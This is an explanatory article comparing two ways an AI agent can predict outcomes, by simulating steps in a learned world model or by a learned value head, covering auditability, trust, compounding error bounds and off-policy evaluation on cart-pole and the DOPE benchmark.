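# Predicting outcomes by simulating each step or by learned value estimates: which can be checked and trusted

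## Two ways to predict how a course of action will turn out

An AI system that acts over many steps, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a software agent, has to predict how a course of action will turn out before choosing it. It can do this in two ways. It can simulate the course of action, using a learned model of the environment to predict what follows each action in turn, and then score the result. Or it can use a neural network that takes in the present situation and outputs a single number for how well things will go, without predicting the steps in between.

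When a system predicts in steps, an inspector can compare each step with what later happens. Whether that makes the prediction easier to check or safer to rely on depends on what the steps consist of and how the system uses them. The terms for discussing this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

### Policies, returns and values

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it as a mapping from the task and everything the agent has observed and done so far to probabilities over actions. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount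 factor, γ (gamma), from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a short corridor with a goal at one end. With γ = 0 only the move into the goal has any value, while with γ = 1 every move has the same value, since the agent can always reach the goal eventually. With γ = 0.9 the shortest path has the highest value.

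The value of a state *s* under a policy π is the return to expect from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;s_t=s\Big]$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward *k* steps later, and the expectation averages over chance in the environment and in the policy's choices. The same definition works for a state together with a first action. A value depends on the policy, so a chess position is worth more to a stronger player. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, and γ is 1, then the value is the probability of success, as Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*. Nobody observes a value directly. For example, a log shows whether a delivery arrived, but not whether it had a 70% chance of arriving.

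### Rollouts in a world model

A world model predicts the next state or observation from the present one and an action. To make a rollout, the system starts from a real state, lets the policy pick an action, has the world model predict the next state, gives that predicted state back to the policy, and repeats. Every prediction after the first therefore starts from an earlier prediction. A reward model, or a known scoring rule, assigns a reward to each predicted step, and the discounted sum of those rewards is an estimate of the value. Where chance plays a part, one rollout is only one possible future, so the system runs several and averages:

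$$\hat V^{\pi}(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^{k}\,\hat r^{(i)}_{k}$$

*N* is the number of rollouts, *K* their length, and $\hat r^{(i)}_{k}$ the reward predicted at step *k* of rollout *i*. *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) already used this method, averaging total discounted reward over simulated trajectories. In *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024) need only one rollout per estimate because their model and policy are deterministic. They stop each rollout after 1,000 steps, by which point their discount factor of 0.99 would shrink a reward to about 0.00004 of its undiscounted value.

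Predicted states take many forms. In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) include pixels, objects, physical variables, symbols and learned features, and treat turning a prediction back into an observation as optional. Wissmann and colleagues' model, used to balance a pole on a moving cart, predicts four physical quantities (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), all of which an engineer can plot against the real cart's values. The model in *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) generates robot video, and the policy chooses its next actions from the last generated frame, so a wrong frame can change both the predicted outcome and what the policy does next. For a text environment, Gao and colleagues train a language model to predict the message a simulated household will return after a command such as heating a mug.

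Other rollouts consist only of latent states, which are internal vectors that stand for states and can't be read until something decodes them. The planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) encodes the current observation and the goal, steps the latent state forward through a candidate plan, and scores the plan on the final latent state alone, without needing an image. DreamerV3, a well-known system that trains its policy on such rollouts, has a decoder that reconstructs observations on a separate branch, but its policy and value network both read the latent state, according to *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Developers accept the loss of readability because latent predictions typically take less computation and are more useful for planning, according to the survey *World Models* (2026).

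Zhu notes that latent states need not correspond one to one with states of the real environment. Zhu also notes that good prediction in latent space guarantees little by itself, since an encoder that turned every observation into the same vector would make the next vector perfectly predictable but give the agent no information. Some systems, such as MuZero, do not train their latent states to represent the environment at all.

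### Value heads

A value head is a network output that developers train to give the value directly. Many papers call it a critic or a value network. Developers train it by moving its output towards a target number for each state in the data, which is called value regression. The target has two common sources.

One is the finished return. The agent completes an episode, the developers add up the rewards from each state to the end, and the head learns to output that sum. *π*0.6* (2025), a paper on a robot-control model of the same name, uses this method. The robot loses one point per step and receives a large penalty for failure, so in a successful episode the target is minus the number of steps remaining. The head outputs a probability for each of 201 ranges of return, and the value is the average weighted by those probabilities. According to Murphy, the drawbacks of finished returns are that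 they vary a lot between episodes and that training has to wait for the episode to end.

The other source of targets is the value head itself. In bootstrapping, the target for the present state is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, $r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Real outcomes enter only at the end of an episode, and repeated updates carry them back to earlier states. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, train a robot's value head only on final success or failure. The target for the last moment of an episode is the real outcome, 1 or 0. The target for each earlier moment is the estimate that a slowly updated copy of the network gives one observation later. They prove that in the ideal case, with exact regression on the true distribution of episodes, this recovers the correct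 probability of success at every moment. However, Murphy notes that bootstrapping can diverge when the estimator is a neural network.

Suppose a robot does everything right until it drops the cup in the last second. Training on finished returns treats every moment of that episode as leading to failure, including those when the robot acted well. Bootstrapping first lowers the estimate for the moment just before the drop, and the change reaches earlier moments only through later updates. It is also common to mix the two methods, using a few real rewards followed by the head's own estimate.

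### A delivery in three stages

For example, a courier robot might have to load a parcel, drive it across town and hand it over at the door. It earns a reward of 1 if the parcel reaches the customer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so the value at dispatch is the probability of delivery. A world model predicts that loading succeeds 95% of the time, that the drive succeeds in 90% of the cases where loading did, and that the handover succeeds in 80% of the cases that get that far. About 684 out of 1,000 rollouts therefore end with a reward of 1, since 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684. A value head outputs 0.90 for the same situation, and nothing so far shows which estimate is more accurate.

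The engineers then learn from the logs that the drive succeeds only 60% of the time. They replace 0.90 with 0.60, and the rollout estimate drops to 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.456. They also know which part of the model was wrong, so they can inspect the roads. The value head's estimate was off by 0.444, compared with 0.228 for the rollout's original estimate. Once enough deliveries have finished, the engineers can easily see that about 46 in 100 arrive instead of the expected 90. But the error shows up only in those final outcomes, and the value head's 0.90 has no separate parts that an engineer could check to find the mistake. Retraining on the new outcomes may well correct the estimate without anyone learning what was wrong.

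Logs of the separate stages can also reveal errors that don't show up in the final outcomes. If the model had predicted 60% for the drive and 80% for the handover, but the true rates were 80% and 60%, the overall prediction would still look correct because the product is 0.456 either way.

The contrast is slightly weaker if the engineers can rerun the value head at each stage of a recorded delivery. *π*0.6* shows such a trace for a robot, and the drops in value coincide with the robot's mistakes. A drop in one episode may be a correct response to bad luck, but Wu and colleagues prove that, over many episodes, a correct success probability should neither rise nor fall on average from one moment to the next. Suppose the courier's value head outputs 0.93 once the parcel is loaded and 0.96 after a successful drive. With four in ten drives failing and a failed delivery worth 0, the average after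 the drive is 0.6 × 0.96, or about 0.58. The fall from 0.93 to 0.58 indicates that most of the error concerns the drive. Engineers need the same stage-by-stage logs to find this out, and the value head still contains no predicted success rate for the drive that they could correct.

### Four questions for an audit

Auditing a prediction means finding out what it depends on and whether those parts are sound. The courier example is designed to make this easy, because the stages have names, the estimate is their product, the logs cover each stage, and arrival is the only outcome that matters. Real systems can fall short in each of these ways.

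People can read some intermediate predictions directly, such as a pole's angle or a sentence about a mug. They can't read a latent vector directly, and an auditor who decodes it into a picture is also trusting the decoder. A plain value head makes no intermediate predictions.

A system might display a sensible-looking future and reach its conclusion by another route, so a checker also needs to know whether the final estimate depends on the intermediate predictions. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, ran a similar test on robot controllers that generate a short visual future alongside their actions. They altered only the generated future. Adding heavy noise to its content changed the actions by less than 1% and made no substantial difference to success. Reversing its order, under conditions unlike the training data, changed the actions by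 13 to 14% and cut success by 24 to 32%. The generated future therefore influenced the robot mainly through the order of events, and an auditor who inspected the objects in it would have been checking something that hardly affected the actions. The experiment concerns actions, but the same test can be applied to an outcome estimate by changing an intermediate prediction and seeing whether the final number changes.

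How right an intermediate prediction looks is a weak guide to whether it is correct. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) reports tests of nine models that turn a still image into video. The researchers altered the physical set-up and compared the videos from before and after the change. In some pairs, events unfolded almost identically although the alteration should have changed the outcome. Other pairs differed in the wrong way. The best results for preserving motion that the alteration should not have affected were only around 0.25 to 0.30 on an overlap score from 0 to 1.

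A rollout can also leave out something that matters. Every stage of the courier's rollout could be accurate and the van could still block an ambulance, because the rollout includes no predictions about ambulances. A rollout also has to stop at some point, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that what happens beyond the horizon of reliable prediction still bears on the decision.

### Three questions about trust

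Whether a prediction can be trusted is a separate question from whether an auditor can understand it, because a fully understood prediction may be worthless and a value head that nobody can interpret may be accurate for years.

Estimates may be inaccurate for unfamiliar actions, because records of past behaviour do not determine the effects of actions that nobody took. The records can mislead even about actions that people did take, if hidden factors influenced those choices. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) constructs a family of two-action environments in which any learner that has only the records must do worse than the best choice in at least one environment, however many records it has. A single informative trial of an action removes the problem. World models and value heads trained on the same records both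 fill the gaps in that evidence by generalising.

"Accurate" can also mean either that a model ranks policies in the right order or that it correctly estimates how well each one performs. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) points out that a model which underestimates every policy by the same amount still ranks them correctly. In the paper's two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure, the model's ranking of 45 policies agreed with the real one at 0.962 and 0.800, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is enough for choosing between policies, but deciding whether the best one is good enough to deploy requires an accurate estimate of its performance.

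A single estimate such as 0.90 doesn't indicate how uncertain it is, since it might be based on ten thousand similar deliveries or on none. A head that outputs a whole distribution describes how much outcomes vary, but in a situation unlike the training data, the distribution can be just as wrong as a single number. Repeated rollouts of one world model have the same weakness because they share the model's mistakes. *Towards Safe World Models* adds that confidence that matches the frequency of errors on average may still be wrong for the particular plans a system selects.

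A predictor may become less reliable when a policy is optimised against it. Picking the highest-scoring of many options favours those whose scores are too high by mistake, and training a policy to raise its score searches for such mistakes far more thoroughly. When the predictor is a world model, the result is called model exploitation. The policy scores well because the model is wrong, and does worse in reality. A value head can have similar errors that a policy could exploit. Real returns can also fall without predicted returns rising, which happened on average in both tasks when Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task further against a frozen world model.

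## How error builds up in rollouts and in value regression

A world model makes a small error at each predicted step, and a value head trained by bootstrapping picks up a small error at each round of training. Researchers have derived upper bounds on how much these errors can accumulate, though typical errors are often much smaller. An auditor can still use the derivations, because they show what has to be true before anyone can rely on a prediction.

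### The simulation lemma

The basic result for rollouts is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. It bounds the error from computing a policy's value in an imperfect model. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model's rewards are correct. Values then lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Suppose also that, from every state, the model's next-state probabilities are within ε of the true ones in total variation, which is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With ε = 0.01, the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability at each step.

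Write $V$ for the true value and $\hat V$ for the value in the model. Let $P$ and $\hat P$ stand for averaging over the next state, in reality and in the model. Each value equals the present reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The rewards cancel, which leaves

$$V-\hat V=\gamma\,(P-\hat P)\,V+\gamma\,\hat P\,(V-\hat V)$$

The part with $P-\hat P$ is the harm from one wrong step. Moving a share ε of the probability between states whose values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ) changes the average by at most ε/(1 − γ). The rest is the error already present at the next state, discounted once. If *E* is the largest error at any state, then

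$$E\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\gamma E,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the lemma's upper bound on the value error is 99. Since no value can exceed 100, the bound guarantees almost nothing about a model that places 99% of the probability correctly at every step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this is too pessimistic. The usual proof charges a fresh ε at every step, even for probability that the model has already misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap. At least a share 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε)^t remains after *t* steps, and only the remainder can cause an error. With exact rewards, their limit is

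$$|V-\hat V|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For the same figures this gives 100 − 50.25, or about 50. (The paper measures the one-step error on a scale twice as large and includes a term for wrong rewards.) No general limit can be lower, because a simple example reaches it. In the example, a machine earns 1 per step forever, but the model gives it a 1% chance of breaking down for good at each step. The true value is 100 and the model's value is 50.25. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses this form of the lemma to work out how far ahead an agent can safely plan.

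In the courier example, the only reward comes at the end. For such tasks, *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error over *H* steps by *H*ε, or by 1 if that is smaller, plus any error in scoring the final state. Fifty steps with a 1% error at each could therefore shift a success probability by up to 0.5. Counting overlap as above lowers this to 0.39.

A real model comes near these limits only if its mistakes mostly push the value in one direction and swap good states for bad ones. If it confuses two states from which the policy does equally well, the value does not change. But the guarantee requires ε to hold at every state, and we can estimate ε from a log only for the states the log contains.

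### When one step widens a gap

Total variation is a poor measure of error in predicted positions and speeds. A model that places a cart a millimetre from its true position has a total variation error of 1, the same as a model that is wrong by a metre. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the probability has to move. When each prediction is a single point, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the points.

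Their result depends on the Lipschitz constant *L*, the largest factor by which one step can widen the gap between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. With *L* = 1.1, a step can widen a gap by up to 10%. With *L* = 0.9, every step shrinks it by at least 10%. If the one-step error is at most ε, then after *H* steps of a fixed sequence of actions the predicted state is off by at most

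$$\varepsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

Over 50 steps this comes to about 1,164ε for *L* = 1.1 and 9.95ε for *L* = 0.9. A one-step error of a millimetre could grow to more than a metre in the first system, which is unstable like a pencil balanced on its tip, and stay under a centimetre in the second, which is stable like a marble settling in a bowl. Asadi and colleagues prove the result with *L* as the smaller of the model's and the environment's constants, so a smooth model can limit the error even in an environment that isn't smooth.

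The corresponding limit on value error is finite only if γ*L* is below 1. Otherwise the gaps widen at least as fast as discounting shrinks their importance. For models whose states are graphs, *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds a similar threshold, beyond which an error term grows exponentially. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the formula above for latent states too. But a distance between latent vectors has no physical unit, so an auditor can't tell from its size whether the error matters.

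These formulas assume that the actions stay the same, but a policy that reacts to predicted states will choose different actions once the prediction drifts. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) allows for this by replacing *L* with *L*(1 + *L*π), where *L*π measures how sharply the policy's actions change with the state. This treats every reaction as widening the gap, though a good controller often narrows it. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a limit on the error that gets tighter when the policy and model together pull nearby states closer. Wissmann and colleagues found that a reacting policy kept long rollouts accurate on the cart and pole.

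### Rollouts leave the logged states

Developers usually measure one-step error by giving the model real states from a log. But a rollout feeds the model its own predictions, which may be unlike any state in the log.

Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrates the problem with a simple video game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone. It can predict everything perfectly except a bullseye's next position when the bullseye is in the centre, because one image doesn't show which way it is moving.

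The model with the lowest possible one-step error was nearly useless for planning, even though a player can score without hitting a bullseye. When it drew a bullseye wrongly, it produced an image that never appears in the real game. Its training hadn't covered such images, so it made more mistakes in the next one. After a few steps, it predicted a low probability that the targets still existed. Another model of the same type made the same errors on real images, so the two would score the same on one-step tests that use those images. But the second model gave sensible predictions when it received a flawed image, so its rollouts recovered.

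Talvitie's remedy is to train the model on its own output. The model and the environment run side by side with the same actions, and the model learns to predict the true next state even when its input is a wrong state from its own rollout. Talvitie proves that, when the environment is deterministic and the actions don't depend on the state, error measured this way bounds value error more tightly than ordinary one-step error does.

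If the environment involves chance, the method can penalise a perfect model. Suppose a coin lands heads in the environment but tails in the rollout, and is not flipped again. The model correctly predicts that its own coin will still show tails, but the method counts this as an error because the real coin shows heads. An auditor who compares single rollouts with single real episodes has the same problem, and can avoid it by comparing frequencies over many episodes, as with the courier's stages.

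As the policy changes, rollouts also move away from familiar states. *Live in the Moment* (Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2023) studied MBPO, a method that trains a policy on short rollouts from a learned model. It compared the model's error on data from all the policies so far with its error on fresh data from the current policy. In simulated robots, the model was less accurate for the current policy, which the rollouts use. Training the model to convergence on the existing data hardly reduced its error on new data.

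### Bootstrapping passes errors backwards

Value heads do not make rollouts, but bootstrapping creates a similar chain. Suppose that in each round the developers compute the bootstrapping target for every state and refit the network so that it matches every target to within δ. If the old estimates were wrong by at most *E*, the discounted estimates in the targets are wrong by at most γ*E*, and the new estimates by at most γ*E* + δ. Over many rounds the error settles at or below

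$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, a fitting error of 0.5 can grow to 50.

The simulation lemma uses the same recursion, with δ equal to γε/(1 − γ), the most that a one-step error in probability could change the value. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, δ is 0.99 and the worst-case error is 99, the same as for a value head that misses its targets by 0.99. The lemma's extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) only converts an error in probability into an error in value, so the basic bounds give no reason to think that simulating steps makes errors build up faster than bootstrapping does. Lobel and Parr's improvement has no direct counterpart for value heads, though, because it relies on the fact that a model can misplace the same probability only once.

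Error builds up less when value estimates rely on fewer bootstraps. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) shows that if each bootstrap adds at most a fixed error, the total grows at most in proportion to the number of bootstraps. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) considers targets that sum the rewards over *h* steps before using the value head. This changes the factor 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ^h), reducing it from 100 to about 10.5 for γ = 0.99 and ten steps.

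All this assumes that the network fits its targets at every state. If the data omit a state that the policy would reach, no target constrains the estimate there, and its error spreads back to the estimates for states that the data do cover.

### A small Bellman error can hide a large value error

Nobody can observe the value error directly, so developers often look at the Bellman error, which is the gap between an estimate and its own bootstrapping target. If the Bellman error is zero at every state, the values are correct. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) explain in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* why a small but nonzero Bellman error is weak evidence that the values are accurate.

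The Bellman error at one state equals the value error there minus γ times the average value error at the next state, so errors in the same direction cancel. With γ = 0.99, a value head that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 1. A head that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, though it is a hundred times more accurate. An average absolute Bellman error of 1 can correspond to an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

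Missing data make this problem worse. Fujimoto and colleagues describe an environment with no rewards, so every true value is 0. The data contain a single transition, from one state to another. A value head could assign 99 to the first state and 100 to the next. With γ = 0.99, the Bellman error on the data is exactly zero because 0.99 × 100 = 99, even though both estimates are wrong.

The problem also appeared in experiments that compared two training methods on simulated walking and running robots. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the estimate and its target together to minimise the gap between them, while fitted Q-evaluation holds the target fixed during each update, as ordinary bootstrapping does. On the Humanoid robot with the noisiest data, choosing between the methods by Bellman error would have selected the much less accurate one. Residual minimisation reached a mean squared Bellman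 error of 0.07, compared with about 484 for fitted Q-evaluation, but its value error was 63% of the average true value, compared with 10% for fitted Q-evaluation.

Fujimoto and colleagues found that Bellman error correlated strongly with value error among heads trained by the same method when the data came from the policy being evaluated. Developers can therefore use Bellman error to follow the progress of one training run, but not to certify the result.

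The typical size of the value error depends on whether the small errors at each step have the same sign. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, analyse a chain of states without discounting and with a known value at the end. In this chain, the value error at any state equals the sum of the Bellman errors from that state onwards. If the Bellman errors behave like random noise with little correlation between steps, they largely cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps. A hundred errors of 0.01 then add up to about 0.1. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 1, which is the whole range of a success probability.

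Both patterns seem to occur. With γ = 0.99, independent Bellman errors would produce value errors about seven times their size. Fujimoto and colleagues trained heads on a single recorded run of 1,000 steps and found ratios of value error to Bellman error close to both the minimum possible, 0.5, and the maximum, 100. The square-root rule is therefore a reasonable first guess for a new value head, but a poor basis for a safety margin because the actual ratio can be much higher.

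*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested value learning in a chain of states where the true values were known. Bootstrapping after every step led to large value errors on long chains, and changing the training settings did not fix them.

### Finished returns need the right policy

Training on finished returns removes the chain of estimates. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) notes that a sum of observed rewards contains none of the errors that a network would have made at the steps in between. The remaining error comes from the randomness of the rewards, the fitting of the network, and any difference between the policy that produced the data and the one being evaluated.

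That last difference can be serious. If a new policy drives the courier van, records of the old policy's deliveries don't measure the new policy's returns. Xu and colleagues show that every inferior action in the log pulls the observed return below the value under the better policy. Suppose each of the 49 logged actions after the first lowers the expected return by 0.01. A 50-step return is then too low by 0.49 on average, and collecting more of the same data will not correct this bias. To evaluate a new policy this way, developers have to let it act and wait for the outcomes, which may be unacceptable if failures are dangerous.

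When developers mix finished returns with bootstrapping, using a longer run of real rewards reduces the number of bootstraps but exposes the estimate to more of the old policy's mistakes. Xu and colleagues choose the length separately for each part of the log. Their method continues through a logged action only if the value head rates it at least as highly as the best of several sampled alternatives. In a puzzle with known values, the method gave the lowest error at every length they tried. However, most of the targets still covered only one or a few steps, and the choice of length depends on the value head that the developers are trying to correct.

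### Whether predicting the steps costs accuracy

Lee and colleagues directly compare the two ways of predicting. They study software that writes machine-learning programs and, before running either of two programs, must guess which will score higher. A simulated run depends only on the task description and the code, so it contains no new evidence about the real run. They prove that no selector that simulates first can beat the best possible selector that decides directly from the same inputs.

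The proof compares ideal decision rules, and a real network may be far from ideal. Working through the steps can help a limited network make better use of what it has. The error bounds also leave open how well a real network will perform. The simulator's bound contains *H* times the one-step error, while the direct predictor's bound contains only its own error, which the theory doesn't guarantee is small.

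They also give an example in which a simulator learns the wrong thing. Each program produces a log with one entry that determines the reward and ten irrelevant ones, and the model has to describe all eleven with a single probability. It fits the irrelevant entries because there are more of them, so it picks the worse program every time. The same model trained on the reward entry alone picks the better one. The example is artificial, but a video model that spends most of its capacity on the background could fail in a similar way.

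In their experiment, a direct predictor chose the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 test pairs, while general-purpose language models reached 53 to 62%. The direct predictor scored 54.5% before it trained on 5,000 pairs with known results, so the experiment shows the benefit of learning from real outcomes. It does not isolate the effect of leaving out the intermediate steps, because the researchers did not compare the predictor with a simulator trained on the same runs.

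### Short rollouts that end in a value estimate

Many systems combine the two methods. They simulate *H* steps and then let a value head estimate everything after that:

$$\hat V_H(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\hat r_k+\gamma^H\,V(\hat s_H)\Big]$$

The average runs over rollouts, and $\hat s_H$ is the last simulated state. With *H* = 0, the combined estimate comes from the value head alone. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes several versions. Model-based value expansion uses the combined estimate as a training target for the value head. STEVE computes it with several models and several rollout lengths, and favours the combinations whose estimates vary least. MBPO starts short rollouts from real states and trains both its policy and its value head on the simulated steps.

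A longer rollout gives the value head's error less weight but adds more model error. Xiao and colleagues prove that the model's contribution is at most

$$K\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t+1}\,W_t$$

where $W_t$ is the average one-step error at the states the policy really reaches after *t* steps, and *K* measures how steeply the estimated value changes from state to state. If the value head itself is wrong by at most η, this adds $\gamma^H\eta$. One more step therefore lowers the total limit only if $\gamma K W_H$ is smaller than (1 − γ)η. For γ = 0.99 and a value head that may be off by 10, the extra step has to cost less than 0.1.

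If the model were equally accurate everywhere, that condition would hold at every step or at none, and the best rollout length would be either unlimited or zero. A moderate length makes sense because models are usually more accurate in some places than in others. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a maze of four rooms and a model that is perfect in three and completely wrong in the fourth. Learning with a fixed rollout length failed. Their method, which shortens rollouts where it predicts large model errors, learned faster than both the fixed-length method and one without a model. It makes those predictions with another bootstrapped network, so an auditor would have to check that network too.

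A short rollout also leaves most of the estimate unexplained. With γ = 0.99, the value head's output still has a weight of about 0.90 after ten steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simulated steps can contribute at most 9.6 to a value that may be as high as 100. An auditor could confirm all ten predicted steps and still know little about whether the estimate is right.

### Predicting several steps at once

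Another way to limit compounding error is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, train a separate function for each number of steps ahead. One predicts the state after one action, another the state after two, and so on, all starting from the same real state. Over *H* steps, the main term in their upper bound on value error grows with *H*(*H* − 1)/2 for an ordinary one-step model and with *H* − 1 for the multi-step model. For 50 steps, these factors are 1,225 and 49. A smaller term still grows with *H*(*H* − 1)/2 in both bounds, because longer action sequences are harder to learn.

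In tests on three standard control tasks, with predictions up to eight steps ahead, the multi-step model did as well as the one-step model or better, and it was more accurate when predicting more steps ahead. But developers have to train *H* functions instead of one.

The method also changes how an auditor can use the intermediate predictions. In an ordinary rollout, the state predicted for step 20 depends on the one predicted for step 10. In the multi-step model, an intermediate prediction affects later ones only through the actions the policy chooses in response to it. An auditor can still compare each predicted state with what happens, but if the actions are fixed in advance, correcting the prediction for step 10 would not change the prediction for step 20.

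## Estimating a policy's return from logged data: cart-pole and the DOPE benchmark

The most direct way to compare rollouts with value heads is to give both the same log and measure how well each predicts the return of the same policy. Researchers call this task off-policy evaluation, because other policies usually produced the log. It matters most in fields such as healthcare and robotics, where collecting new data is often expensive and can be dangerous (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021, *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*).

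### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation, or FQE, is value regression for one fixed policy. Q is the usual symbol for the value of a state together with a first action. The log is a list of single transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For each transition, the bootstrapping target is

$$r_t+\gamma\,Q\big(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

where π is the policy under evaluation and Q is the network's estimate from the previous round. After the last round, the developers average Q over the starting states to get one number for the policy.

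FQE can evaluate a policy that has never acted because it takes the first action from the log and the next one from π. Suppose the courier van's log shows the old driver turning into a narrow street, where the new policy would slow down. If the network estimates a 0.80 chance of delivery after slowing down there, the target for the turn is 0.80, whatever the old driver did next. But the 0.80 is only a guess if nobody in the log ever slowed down in such a street.

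Rollouts in a world model trained on the same transitions also require extrapolation when the log lacks the relevant actions. The world model predicts what happens in the street, whereas FQE estimates the return from the whole rest of the delivery.

### Balancing a pole on a cart

Wissmann and colleagues compared the two methods on the cart and pole. Their log contained 20,000 transitions from a policy that pushed the cart left or right at random. The pole fell after about 22 steps on average, so the log had no examples near the ends of the track. The reward was 1 for an upright pole on a centred cart and shrank as the pole tilted or the cart moved off centre. With γ = 0.99, no value could exceed 100. The world model consisted of four small networks, each predicting the change in one of the four physical quantities, and another network predicted the reward.

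The researchers compared both sets of estimates with the policy's actual returns. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, was 3.9 for the 1,000-step rollouts and 26.1 for FQE. The correlation with the true return was 0.99 for rollouts and 0.70 for FQE.

FQE's network was large enough to represent the values. When the researchers trained a network of the same size to reproduce the rollout estimates, its error was 6.4. The most likely cause of FQE's poor result is its bootstrapped targets, although a better-tuned version might have narrowed the gap. The test also shows that developers can train a fast value head to reproduce rollout estimates with a modest loss of accuracy, but the network's output no longer includes the simulated steps.

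The 1,000-step rollouts were accurate even though a balanced pole is unstable and small errors grow. The researchers explain this by comparing two kinds of rollout. In blind rollouts, where the actions were fixed in advance, the predicted and real poles drifted apart, and no model stayed close for hundreds of steps, however long its training. In informed rollouts, where the policy chose each action based on the current simulated state, the predictions stayed close to the real trajectory for every model except one that had trained for a single pass through the data. Even a model trained for ten passes, whose one-step error was much larger than the best model's, strayed only slightly.

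The policy corrects the model's errors. If the model tips the pole slightly too far to the left, the policy pushes the cart left and brings the simulated pole back towards upright. The same policy keeps the real pole near upright, so the two poles end up in nearly the same place and the error fades instead of growing. The worst-case bounds for fixed actions don't apply to this kind of rollout.

Wissmann and colleagues also used rollouts in a method that learns a new policy from the log. A policy counted as perfect if it kept the pole up for at least 5,000 steps in all 1,000 test episodes. The ordinary version of the method, which bootstraps, produced a perfect policy in 3.8% of its training rounds, compared with 23.3% for the version with rollout estimates in its targets.

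The task suits rollouts unusually well. It has only four state variables, and nothing is random once an episode has started. A push also affects the pole in the same way everywhere on the track, so a model trained only on data from the centre can extrapolate to the ends. Extrapolating is harder for a value head, because the value does depend on where the cart is. Most importantly, the correction works only if the policy stabilises the system. A policy that sometimes lets the pole fall may do so at different moments in the model and in reality. Rollouts could therefore be less accurate for bad policies, which an evaluator most needs to identify.

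### How DOPE scores an estimate

Fu and colleagues built DOPE, a benchmark for comparing methods on harder tasks. It provides logs from simulated robots, along with policies whose true returns are known from running them in the simulator. One part uses nine tasks from the RL Unplugged collection. Another uses eight environments from the D4RL collection, with several logs for each and 11 policies to evaluate. Many of these policies behave quite differently from the ones that produced the logs.

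The benchmark uses three measures. Absolute error is the average distance between the estimated and true values. Rank correlation compares the order of the policies by estimated value with their true order. It is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. Regret is the return lost by trusting the estimates when choosing a policy. Regret@1 is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy with the highest estimate. Regret@5 instead subtracts the highest true value among the five policies with the highest estimates, so it is never larger than Regret@1.

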